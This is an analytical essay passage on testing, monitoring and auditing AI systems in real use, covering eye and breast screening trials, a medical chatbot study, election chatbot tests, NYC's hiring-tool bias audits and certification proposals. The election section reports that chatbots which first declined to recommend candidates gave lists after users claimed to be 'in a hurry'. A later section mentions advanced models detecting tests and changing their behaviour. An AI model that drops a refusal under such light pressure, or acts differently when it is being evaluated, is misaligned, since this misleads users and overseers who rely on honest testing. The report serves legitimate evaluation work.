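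The model itself was accurate. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reported results for 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system detected 91.4% of vision-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists who checked every image as a safeguard. Specificity was almost the same, at 95.4% and 95.5%. These figures exclude patients whose eyes staff could not photograph. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients for eye disease, poor vision or unreadable images, which is a lot of work for a country short of specialists.

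Google later licensed the model to partners in India and Thailand, after the model had supported more than 600,000 screenings, according to HIT Consultant, so the early trouble in the clinics did not mean the system was useless. But the fix for unnecessary referrals was to change who looked at rejected images, and a test of the model's accuracy would hardly have suggested that change.

### Medical advice from a chatbot

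Nurses are trained and do the same task many times a day, while someone who asks a chatbot about a headache may never have done so before. Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne and colleagues tested this situation in an Oxford-led study, released as a preprint in 2025 and later published in Nature Medicine. They gave 1,298 people medical scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

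The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any other source they liked. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people without an assigned chatbot did at least as well as those with one. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that the chatbots led to worse results than a Google search, and attributes this to how volunteers prompted them.

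In the conversations, some participants left out important symptoms, and the chatbots did not always ask about them. Even when a chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, the participant often left it out of the final answer. The researchers also replaced the participants with patients simulated by a language model, but these simulations did not predict the problems real people had. A developer who tests a chatbot only on simulated users may therefore overestimate how well it works with real people.

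A product for the public has to work with the questions people ask, even when they forget to mention details that a doctor would ask about.

All three models are old, and newer ones may be better at getting users to describe their symptoms. More medical knowledge alone would probably not have helped much, since these models already identified a relevant condition in nearly every scenario. The participants also had no real symptoms. Someone in pain might describe it more fully, or might panic and leave out more.

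Errors of context are also a problem when the user is a professional. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) identified 178 failures across 148 patients in a language model's reviews of their medicines. Failures of contextual reasoning outnumbered factual errors by six to one, so a quiz on drug facts would have covered only about one failure in seven.

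### Breast screening in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial tested an AI system in real mammography screening and found it noninferior to standard screening for the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious findings for them. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two groups in equal numbers, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026).

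Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that, in earlier results, screening with AI found 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, because some grow too slowly ever to cause harm. The final results therefore concern interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines these as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

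| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening | About 338 | About 262 |
| Sensitivity | About 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The standard group's sensitivity and both specificities come from epocrates, a reference service for doctors. The other approximate figures follow from them. If the interval cancers are the missed cases, 93 missed cancers and a sensitivity of 73.8% imply about 262 cancers found in the standard group. An increase of 29% gives about 338 found in the other group. With 82 missed, that group's sensitivity is 338 / (338 + 82), or about 80.5%.

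Lund University describes the result as 12% fewer interval cancers. Kohli (2026), in *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening*, goes further, writing that AI "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%. With counts this small, a rough 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.65 to 1.19, so the true effect could be a large reduction or a modest increase. The trial's formal finding was non-inferiority, meaning the AI group did not do worse by more than a margin set in advance. That is still valuable for a method that cuts reading work by 44%.

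Screening found about 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the remaining extra cancers may be ones that standard screening would have found in a later round, and some may never have caused harm. Longer follow-up could help distinguish the two.

MASAI tested a complete routine in which radiologists still made the decisions. A clinic that used the same software to replace radiologists would have no comparable evidence. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says the bar for getting started is "rather low", since a clinic mainly has to connect the software to its existing systems. A clinic with different equipment or less experienced radiologists still needs to check its own results, even if the software is easy to install.

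### Outputs and outcomes

Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, distinguish outputs, which are properties of a system in controlled settings, from outcomes, which are its effects on people, institutions and environments over time. People's decisions connect outputs to outcomes, but they argue that most AI evaluations assess only outputs.

| System | Output | What people do with it | Outcome |
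|---|---|---|---|
| Eye screening | A grade for a photograph | A nurse refers the patient, who may or may not go | The patient keeps or loses sight |
| Breast screening | A risk score and marked areas | Radiologists decide whether to recall the woman | Fewer or more women develop advanced cancer |
| Medical chatbot | A list of possible conditions | The user sees a doctor or waits | The user recovers sooner or later |
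| Voting chatbot | A registration deadline | The voter registers in time or misses it | The voter can or cannot vote |

Regulators have often looked only at a system's outputs. In 2020, *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an MIT Technology Review article, noted that American and European rules for medical AI focused on accuracy and did not explicitly require better results for patients.

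Outputs are still worth measuring because they are quick and cheap to collect and a provider has some control over them. Outcomes can have causes unrelated to the software, as when a patient goes blind because the region has no eye surgeon. Some outcomes are also too rare for a small test to measure. MASAI's figures imply fewer than two interval cancers among 1,000 women in standard screening, so a pilot of that size could not show whether AI changed the number.

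Evaluators can often use a measure from the middle column, such as how soon patients see a specialist, but only if there is good evidence that improving it leads to the outcome. If patients then wait a year for treatment, seeing the specialist sooner may not save anyone's sight.

### What each method can show

| Method | Who acts on the output | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
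| Silent running | Nobody | Accuracy and number of flags on live cases | No information about users |
| Staged pilot | A few staff or sites | Problems with the routine, and common harms | Misses rare harms |
| Randomised trial | One of two comparable groups | Whether the system changes an outcome | Slow, and tests one version |
| Field testing in ARIA | Recruited users | How ordinary people use and misuse a system | Artificial tasks |
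| FRAME | Large panels of recruited users | How human use differs from scripted use | Artificial tasks, and no results yet |

In silent running, a hospital hides the system's output from staff and later compares it with what happened to the patients. This exposes nobody to a bad recommendation, and the Thai clinics could have used it to learn how many photographs the system would reject. Finding out whether the system was right may take a while. *AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions* describes a test of Google's mammography system in which researchers followed patients for three months to find out who had cancer.

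Silent running cannot show whether an accurate alert will change what staff do. For example, an accurate alert for Copenhagen's emergency dispatchers made no clear difference to what they did. If the silent results are good, the next step is usually a staged pilot, in which a few staff use the system while somebody checks their decisions.

The size of a pilot limits what it can rule out. If *n* independent cases pass without a serious harm, the upper end of a 95% interval for the harm rate is roughly 3/*n*. After 300 such cases, the true rate could still be about 1%. If the system handles 100,000 cases a year, that could mean 1,000 people harmed. A deployer can therefore expand use in steps and set a limit on acceptable harm at each step.

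A pilot without a comparison group also makes it hard to tell what caused a change. If patients get antibiotics sooner after a sepsis alert is introduced, the reason may be the alert or a new head nurse. Random assignment deals with this because other influences should affect both groups about equally. It can also be cheaper than people expect. For example, a health authority that plans to introduce a system at 12 clinics over a year can draw lots for the order and use the clinics still waiting as the comparison group.

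NIST's ARIA programme tests AI systems at the stage between the laboratory and full use. It combines model testing, red teaming (in which people try to make a system misbehave) and field testing with ordinary users. Its pilot replaced risky tasks with harmless ones. For example, one application had to discuss television series without revealing the plot, in place of protecting confidential information. A failure in this test harms nobody, but people may try less hard to extract a spoiler than they would to extract a trade secret.

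In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) propose a larger version of this kind of test. Their Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation, or FRAME, is based at Virginia State University. They use "user entropy" to mean the variety in how people phrase questions, interpret answers and adapt their work, and object that benchmarks treat it as noise.

FRAME would run each scenario in two ways. Thousands of remote participants would use a commercial AI system as they normally would and describe what happened, and scripted chatbot sessions would go through the same tasks. The software would log whether participants used the AI, how many steps they took, whether they overrode it and whether they returned to their old way of working. Human reviewers and a language model would then classify both sets of sessions with the same scoring guide.

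A transport company, for instance, could learn which parts of routing and customer notification run well without a dispatcher. If scripted sessions succeed but people keep giving up, the company knows the problem is in how people interact with the system. The Oxford result suggests that scripted sessions are worth comparing with real use.

FRAME is still a plan, and its authors describe it a little generously as testing "in situ". Panel members would pretend to do tasks such as rerouting a lorry, without the pressures of the real job, such as an angry customer on the phone. Sponsoring organisations would pay for the evaluations and help design the scenarios, so they could choose easy ones. Schwartz and Waters want academic and community-oriented standards to govern the panels, which would help if sponsors can't block unfavourable results.

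### The chatbot that researchers test and the one voters use

In autumn 2026 the American nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of how seven AI services answered questions about the midterm elections. The researchers took the questions word for word from popular Google autocomplete searches. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that in an October sample 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. One in three answers from Claude was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four from Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten from ChatGPT.

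McQue's NPR story *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) covered the results. Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), reports that Claude's maker, Anthropic, objected to the researchers collecting part of their data through an API (application programming interface), which software developers use to build a model into their own products. On Claude's website, the model also receives Anthropic's default instructions, so some safeguards may have been missing from the test. The nonprofit replied that it had compared answers from the API and the website and found them comparable.

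Anthropic's objection is plausible, because earlier tests had found differences of this kind. In 2024, Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* compared consumer chatbots' answers with those the outlet had collected through APIs about a month or two earlier. When asked whether a voter could wear a MAGA hat to the polls in Texas, GPT-4 had answered yes through the API, while the consumer version of ChatGPT correctly indicated that Texas bans campaign clothing near polling places. But the consumer versions also made mistakes, including a link from Claude to a website that did not exist.

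The nonprofit's comparison is the right kind of evidence, but it is hard for outsiders to assess because it was internal. Testers could get stronger evidence by putting the same questions through both routes at the same time, repeating each question because answers vary, and publishing both sets of answers. They should also count the questions that only one route gets wrong, since two routes could each get 20% of answers wrong but on different questions.

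Results also depend on when a system is tested. On 17 October, EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) reported that Claude's answers on polling places and identification were due to change later that month. An October sample may therefore describe a product that had already changed by Election Day. The States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) found that Google AI began replacing its written answers to election questions with lists of links around 2 February, while the study was under way. Before the change, 55.6% of its answers mentioned an official state election site, and afterwards none did.

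States United also found no factual errors in its second round, for either Google AI or ChatGPT. The two projects asked different questions in different states, so their results don't show that ChatGPT got worse by October. Voters could still miss information they needed, because ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor.

When NPR tested five chatbots, all of them initially declined to recommend candidates. After the reporter said the user was "in a hurry", four of them gave lists to voters with liberal or conservative preferences. A single-question test would have recorded only the refusals.

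Anthropic replied that such requests made up about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in a September sample. That is about one in fifty of the conversations about elections. After the vote, Anthropic reported that people were much more likely to ask for help choosing in judicial races and on ballot measures, where they presumably knew less. The September figure may therefore understate how often people asked in the last days before the election.

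The API results would matter even if the website performed better, because companies and public bodies build their own chatbots on the same models. A county that builds one has to supply its own safeguards and test the finished product. It should also test in every language it offers. Gardner reports that 32% of Spanish answers about voting were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

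### Monitoring after launch

A deployer needs records that let somebody reconstruct what happened and notice when it changes. For each case, the log should include:

- the date, the version of the model, its settings and the threshold in force;
- whether the system gave a result, and what it was;
- what the user did with the result, including ignoring or overriding it;
- what happened to the person later, where the deployer can find out;
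- any complaint, appeal or correction.

The log should also include enough information to compare results by group, such as by language or clinic, within the limits of privacy law. It is especially important to record what users did. If radiologists suddenly override a system twice as often, either the system has got worse or they have a new reason to distrust it, and a log of outputs alone would not reveal either change.

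Providers and deployers can observe different things. Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from one week, which no city or hospital could do, and learned what people asked about. Counting topics does not show whether the answers were right or whether anyone missed a deadline because of them. An election office could learn more about such errors and their effects from voters who turn up on the wrong day.

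Deployers should set the triggers for a review in advance. Take a screening programme that processes 400 photographs a week, of which the system normally rejects 10%. The weekly share will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points.

If the programme investigates whenever the share of photographs rejected exceeds 13%, it can expect about one false alarm a year. With a limit of 14.5%, chance alone would cause an alarm only about once a decade, so the programme could reasonably pause the system until someone finds the cause. For a clinic with 40 photographs a week, the equivalent of this higher limit is about 24%, and even if the clinic's rejection rate doubled to 20%, the weekly share would stay below the limit about three weeks in four. Small clinics should therefore combine several weeks of data or share their data.

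Some events should prompt a review without waiting for statistical evidence. These include a single death or wrongful loss of income that the system may have caused, and any update to the model, since earlier results may no longer apply. The contract should require the provider to announce updates beforehand, and the deployer can keep a fixed set of test cases to run for each one. The monitoring schedule should also include checks for slow outcomes. A rising rejection rate is visible within a week, but a rise in interval cancers could take two years to appear.

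Many organisations have a procedure for approving a system but none for stopping it. Anyone on duty who sees the system causing harm should be able to pause it without asking the manager in charge of the project. Restarting it can require more senior approval and a new test, because a needless pause usually does less harm than leaving a harmful system running for another week. Where a pause would be dangerous, the deployer can switch to a safer mode. For example, a breast screening clinic could go back to having two radiologists read every image.

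Switching the system off works only if the clinic still has enough radiologists to manage without it. If the clinic has used the 44% saving in reading work to cut staff, it can't easily go back, no matter who is authorized to switch the system off. A deployer should know how many days it could work without the system, and occasionally test this by working without it.

The law requires little of this so far. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that the United States has no standard, mandatory channel for reporting AI failures and no general requirement that deployers monitor their systems. From December 2027 at the earliest, the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale and report serious incidents, and will require deployers to monitor them too.

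### Cost, delay and risk to people

A small hospital cannot afford to run a trial like MASAI. Schwartz and Waters propose sharing the expense by having one organisation test systems for a whole sector. Shared tests can cover how people generally use a product, but each hospital still has to check the system on its own equipment and patients. Silent running is comparatively cheap, and a pilot can use cases that staff would have handled anyway, as in MASAI, where the women were already due for screening.

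A more serious objection is that trials cause delay, which harms the people waiting if the system works. Sweden's overworked radiologists had good reason to want early access to the system MASAI tested. AI also changes so quickly that a trial may describe a model nobody sells any more, as happened with the Oxford study. Evaluators can shorten the wait by publishing interim results, as MASAI did with its safety analysis in 2023, and by reserving long trials for major changes and using quick tests for small updates. Findings about a clinic's routine may still apply after the model is replaced, since poor lighting will cause trouble for the next version too.

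Some people object that a trial exposes patients or benefit applicants to an unproven system. The usual reply is that launching without a trial exposes many more people, with nobody counting the harm. This is convincing when the organisation would otherwise launch the system for everyone, but less so when it would otherwise not launch it at all, because then the trial creates the risk, as it did in Amsterdam.

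Evaluators can limit the risk by starting with silent running, having experts check each decision, and setting a point at which the trial stops. The Thai patients agreed to close observation and were under medical supervision, and specialists checked every image. Consent is harder to obtain for a welfare system, since an applicant who needs the money may not feel free to refuse. A city could instead use the model only to clear people whom caseworkers had already picked for investigation, and check a random sample of those it cleared. Nobody would then face an investigation because of the model, and the city would still learn how often the model cleared someone wrongly.

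## Checking compliance: audits, certificates and enforcement

A hospital can write good criteria, test its scan-reading AI and plan how to monitor it, then let half the plan lapse when money gets tight. Someone has to check whether the work was done, and several parties could do this.

| Who checks | What they can see | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| The team itself (self-assessment) | Everything it thinks to look at | The organisation |
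| Another department (internal audit) | Code, data, records and colleagues | The organisation |
| A hired auditor | What the client hands over | The client |
| A certification body | Documents, interviews and a sample of records | Usually the organisation that wants the certificate |
| A regulator | What the law lets it demand, once it knows where to look | Taxpayers |

In every row but the last, the organisation being examined normally pays for the check. Regulators don't have this conflict of interest, but they often have few staff and no list of who uses AI.

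### Self-assessment and internal audit

The EU's AI Act relies mostly on self-assessment. For most uses on its high-risk list, including hiring, Article 43 lets the provider examine its own system, sign a declaration of conformity and start selling. Providers of biometric systems need an assessment by an outside body unless they have followed harmonised standards. AI inside a product such as a medical device is checked under the law for that product. National authorities can ask for the paperwork afterwards.

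Self-assessment often takes the form of a questionnaire. Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *ComplianceAtlas* that similar answers can hide different faults. Three providers might all answer "partly" when asked whether they control their system's accuracy. One has no measure of accuracy, another measures it only before launch, and the third monitors it in use but hasn't decided what level is too low. The researchers' software reads such answers and identifies the fault. On 41 questionnaire items about nine systems, it scored 0.83 on a measure that combines precision and sensitivity, compared with 0.53 for the best alternative. However, the software depends on honest answers and cannot find faults that those answers don't reveal.

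New York City's government has a similar problem with the AI it uses. A state audit noted that the city relies on its agencies to report their own tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report listed a record number of tools, which may reflect better reporting or just more use of AI.

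Internal auditors can look at code and data that a company would never show an outsider, and they know whom to ask. However, the managers they audit may also control their budget. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team and Microsoft eliminated its Ethics & Society division. The staff may have continued the same work elsewhere in the company, but customers have almost no way to find out.

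### New York's bias audit

The best evidence on hired auditors comes from New York City's Local Law 144. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city enacted the law in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023.

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools", software that scores, ranks or classifies people and substantially assists or replaces a human decision on hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published information about the audit and notified candidates, as DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* explains. The auditor must be independent, with no financial stake in the employer or the result, but the employer still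 chooses and pays the auditor.

The audit centres on one calculation. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, the auditor works out the selection rate, which is the share of applicants whom the tool moves forward. The impact ratio is then

(selection rate of the group) / (selection rate of the most selected group).

If a tool advances 60 of 300 women and 90 of 300 men, the selection rates are 20% and 30%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67. That is below the 0.8 threshold of the American four-fifths rule. For tools that give scores instead of decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

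Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so under this law the city can fine an employer for failing to publish a ratio of 0.67 but not for the ratio itself. Other discrimination laws still apply, so publishing a poor result may give rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit.

### What the ratio leaves out

Suppose an employer replaced its tool with one that picked 30% of applicants at random. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the lower of the two impact ratios would typically be about 0.95 and would almost never fall below 0.8. The employer could publish an excellent audit even though the tool ignores whether applicants can do the job. With 50 men and 50 women, the ratio would fall below 0.8 by chance more than 40% of the time, so a bad result from a small sample isn't very informative either.

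In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed 116 bias audits from 44 published reports, all that they could find up to November 2024. The law allows auditors to use "test data" when there is too little data from real applicants, and 16% of the reports did so. Some of these audits generated applicants' scores with a standard random number function, so their impact ratios have no clear connection to how the tool treats people.

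Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, summarizes the Civil Rights Act of 1964's test for any screening device as "does it actually measure what the job requires?" The bias audit does not check this. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) adds that the Trump administration is attacking the part of federal law that helps to enforce this test. New York's employers may therefore face less federal pressure to show that their tools work.

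Using the median can also hide bias. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job and exactly half of each group scores above the median, both impact ratios are 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 10%, made up of 140 men and 60 women, the women's actual impact ratio for interviews is 6% / 14%, or 0.43. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report differences at every point in the range of scores.

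Missing data caused trouble more often than test data. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their sex or race. If *s* of the *a* known applicants in a group were selected, and *x* applicants gave no information, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere from

*s* / (*a* + *x*) to (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*).

For example, a tool that selects 60 of 200 known women has a selection rate of 30% for women. If another 100 applicants left the question blank, the true rate for women could be as low as 20% or as high as 53%. If the rate for men is 30%, the women's impact ratio could then be 0.67 even though the audit reports 1.0. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 in this way. They acknowledge that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was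 28%.

An employer may also rely on an audit that pools data from many companies, some of which use much stricter cut-offs than it does. In theory, the pool could include none of the employer's applicants.

The audits still have some value because they disclose figures that the public would probably never have seen without the law. In 53% of them, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. A low ratio in a large sample is a good reason to investigate a tool, but a high ratio is much weaker evidence that a tool is fair. One auditor nevertheless declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data were missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone.

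### Who complied

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched employers' websites for the required documents. They spent up to half an hour on each employer, about as long as a determined job seeker might.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
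| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses, and some employers may have sent their notices by email. Even so, 18 out of 391 is very few for a city where automated screening is common.

Nobody can tell whether the other 373 employers broke the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." A missing audit may mean that the employer ignored the law, that it uses no such tool, or that it has decided its tool is out of scope. Employers have a lot of room to decide this, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same software, with one giving its score 60% of the weight and the interview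 40%, and the other weighting them equally. On a literal reading, only the first needs an audit.

When the researchers contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City to comply. That may be a success or a failure of the law, depending on whether the company's recruiters make fairer decisions than the tools did.

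Some employers seem to have paid for audits and then kept them private, according to several auditors interviewed for a companion study. The auditors also said that many tools on the market have impact ratios below 0.8, but only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports the Cornell team collected were that low. Selective publication would explain the difference well, although the researchers could not prove it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories, but it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

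An employer with a bad audit may risk less by breaking the publication rule than by following it, particularly if it doubts that the city will check. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year if the city counts one violation a day, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more.

### How the city enforced the law

In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city department enforcing the law had reviewed 32 bias audits posted by companies and identified one problem. State auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. City staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted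 the city's technology office.

Enforcement depended on complaints. The vendor blog post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* says that the department received only two in two years, and that nine of the auditors' 12 test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached it. Twelve calls is a small sample, and poor routing is probably not the main reason for the lack of complaints. Applicants usually don't know that software has rejected them, and if they see no notice, they can't tell whether the employer was required to give one.

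The department agreed to most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their tools. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement as a result. Their firm, DCI, conducts bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

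The department has since become stronger. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the mayor has given it more money and staff, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). It also has a new research and analytics division. In autumn 2026 Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, as reported in The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. WilmerHale advises companies to list their hiring tools, though the department's recent work has focused at least as much on prices and subscriptions. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* also requires the city to study how automated tools affect employees.

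An inspector who finds no audit still has to establish how much weight the employer gave to a score, so more inspectors will not solve the problem of scope. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the city before they use a tool, and want the city to publish the audits in one place. The city could also require employers who consider their software exempt to file a short statement explaining why. Inspectors could then check a sample of these statements, and proving one false would be much easier than proving that a missing audit broke the law.

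The AI Act avoids part of this problem for hiring. A provider may argue that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow clerical task, but not if the system profiles people. A tool that ranks applicants on their personal characteristics would therefore remain high-risk no matter how much weight the employer gave its score.

### What a process certificate establishes

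New York's auditors measure some aspect of the tool's output, whereas a certificate under the management-system standard ISO/IEC 42001 concerns the organisation. To comply, the organisation must set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct what it finds. The certifier reads documents, interviews staff and checks a sample of records. The certificate is evidence that the organisation was running these processes when the certifier checked.

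EN 18286, the European quality management standard, is aimed more directly at providers of high-risk AI systems. But it gives a presumption of conformity only with the AI Act's quality management requirements, not with others such as those on a system's accuracy.

Suppose the provider of the scan reader sets a minimum sensitivity of 50%, measures 52% in testing, and has a manager sign the form. A demanding certifier might ask how the provider justified such a low threshold. But if the risk assessment contains some justification and the records are complete, the provider could well keep its certificate.

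Process standards still have advantages. One standard can apply to a scan reader, a hiring tool and a chatbot, whereas standards for results would need different measures and thresholds for each. Process checks can also catch neglect early. Before a system is used on any patient, a certifier can see that nobody has planned to monitor it. Processes also outlast individual models, which matters when a provider updates its product every month and no certifier could test each version.

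The argument against certificates is that a buyer may take them as evidence about the product. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten instruments, including ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Act's high-risk rules and NIST's framework. They rated several highly for assurance or for coverage of the system's life cycle, but found that none required evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. They also worry that companies will aim only for the minimum, because they get no further reward for exceeding it.

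Nobody seems to have compared the failure rates of certified and uncertified providers' systems, so it is unclear how well process certificates protect people. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret, since careful companies are probably more likely to seek a certificate. A hospital can still use a certificate as a reason to ask for a test report, a list of known faults and a record of what the provider did about them. A provider with a working management system should have these, and if it can't produce them within a few days, its certificate provides little assurance.

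Trust marks put a label on a product or service so that buyers do not have to read the report behind it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues gave only one of the ten instruments, the Swiss Digital Initiative's Digital Trust Label, a strong rating for its signal to the market. Papademas and colleagues warn that checking a system mainly in the later stages of development, as most marks do, can encourage box-ticking, because by then it may be too late or too expensive to repair a fault in the original data.

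### The proposal to certify outcomes

In July 2026, Papakonstantinou and colleagues proposed independent certification based on what happens when people use a system. They start from the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones won't pay extra for a good one, so sellers have little reason to offer it. Similarly, a company that spends heavily on safety cannot charge more if a careless competitor makes the same claims.

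The proposed certificate would have several tiers. The lowest would use evidence that responsible companies already collect, such as safety tests, monitoring logs and incident records. Each higher tier would require stronger evidence of benefit to users. An independent body would evaluate the whole system in use, including the people and procedures around it, and report the results so that buyers could compare products. The thresholds would rise as measurement improved.

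The idea of tiers comes from LEED, an American rating system for green buildings, and the hope for adoption comes from SOC 2, a voluntary standard for data security. Companies began to demand SOC 2 reports from their suppliers, which made the standard nearly compulsory without any law. Connecticut took a first step towards something similar for AI in June 2026, when its governor signed a law that sets up a pilot programme for independent organisations to verify AI systems.

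Evidence from real use would have exposed several of the failures in earlier cases, including the chatbots that did well on medical scenarios when tested alone but did not help their users. Papakonstantinou and colleagues add that advanced AI models can increasingly detect tests and change their behaviour. But certification would have to overcome problems with access, cost and conflicts of interest.

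Getting the evidence is harder than the proposal suggests. According to the proposal, the evidence largely exists and mainly needs to be standardised and verified. That is plausible for the records AI developers keep, but deployers hold most of the evidence about outcomes. The provider of the scan reader doesn't know which patients later turned out to be ill, and the hospital may be unable to share their records. In New York, auditors struggled to get the data they needed even to calculate something as simple as the impact ratio. A certifier would need contracts with both providers and deployers, and sometimes a legal right to the records.

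The cost of certification depends on what counts as one system. Epic's second sepsis model needed very different thresholds at different hospitals, so a certificate earned at one hospital is weak evidence that the model will work at another. Separate assessments for all 95 organisations that used the model in 2025 would cost more than €3 million at the €35,000 that Amsterdam paid Deloitte, though real prices could be much lower or higher. A certifier could save money by assessing a sample of sites, but it would then be certifying the product in general, and each hospital would have to do its own local check.

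The tiers partly address the cost but weaken the certificate. A system could reach the entry tier without long-term evidence of benefit, so that tier would look much like the existing process certificates. Many buyers will notice that a system is certified but not at which tier. A credible scheme could state on the certificate which evidence is missing, for example "effect on patients not yet measured".

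Under the proposal, certifiers would have no ties to the AI industry. Because companies could still capture a certification body, the proposal also calls for public-interest governance, published methods, outside oversight and checks on whether different certifiers reach the same result. It does not settle who pays the certifier. If the provider chooses and pays, it can pick the most lenient certifier, as employers can in New York. Wright and colleagues cite research on air pollution which found that third-party auditors, as well as the firms they inspected, reported false data. It would be safer to collect a fee from every provider, assign certifiers at random and have someone else repeat a few of the assessments.

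Even an accurate certificate might have little effect, because, as the paper concedes, buyers often care more about price, convenience or brand. It therefore proposes that public purchasers, insurers and investors take the certificate into account. This seems right, and it gives cities and hospitals some power. A large hospital group could ask every bidder for results from three existing customers without waiting for a certification scheme.

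### Telling ethics washing from honest failure

Critics often describe a weak framework as "ethics washing", which means adopting principles for show without changing behaviour. This is a charge about intentions, which are hard to judge from the documents that outsiders mostly see. An insincere framework and a sincere one that fails can look alike, because in both cases the organisation may have a good list of principles and a committee but still have a harmful system.

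Evidence helps distinguish sincere organisations from insincere ones only if one kind is more likely to produce it. Suppose nine in ten sincere organisations publish principles, and so do eight in ten insincere ones. Somebody who began with even odds would raise the probability of sincerity only to 53% after seeing the principles. If one in four sincere organisations would publish a bad test result, compared with one in fifty insincere ones, seeing such a result would instead raise the probability to 93%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why actions that put an organisation at a disadvantage are better evidence of sincerity than statements.

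| What outsiders see | How much it suggests about sincerity |
|---|---|
| Principles, a committee or a certificate | Little, since these are useful for publicity either way |
| No published test results | Little, since lawyers may advise any organisation to keep quiet |
| A bad result that the organisation published itself | Strong evidence of sincerity |
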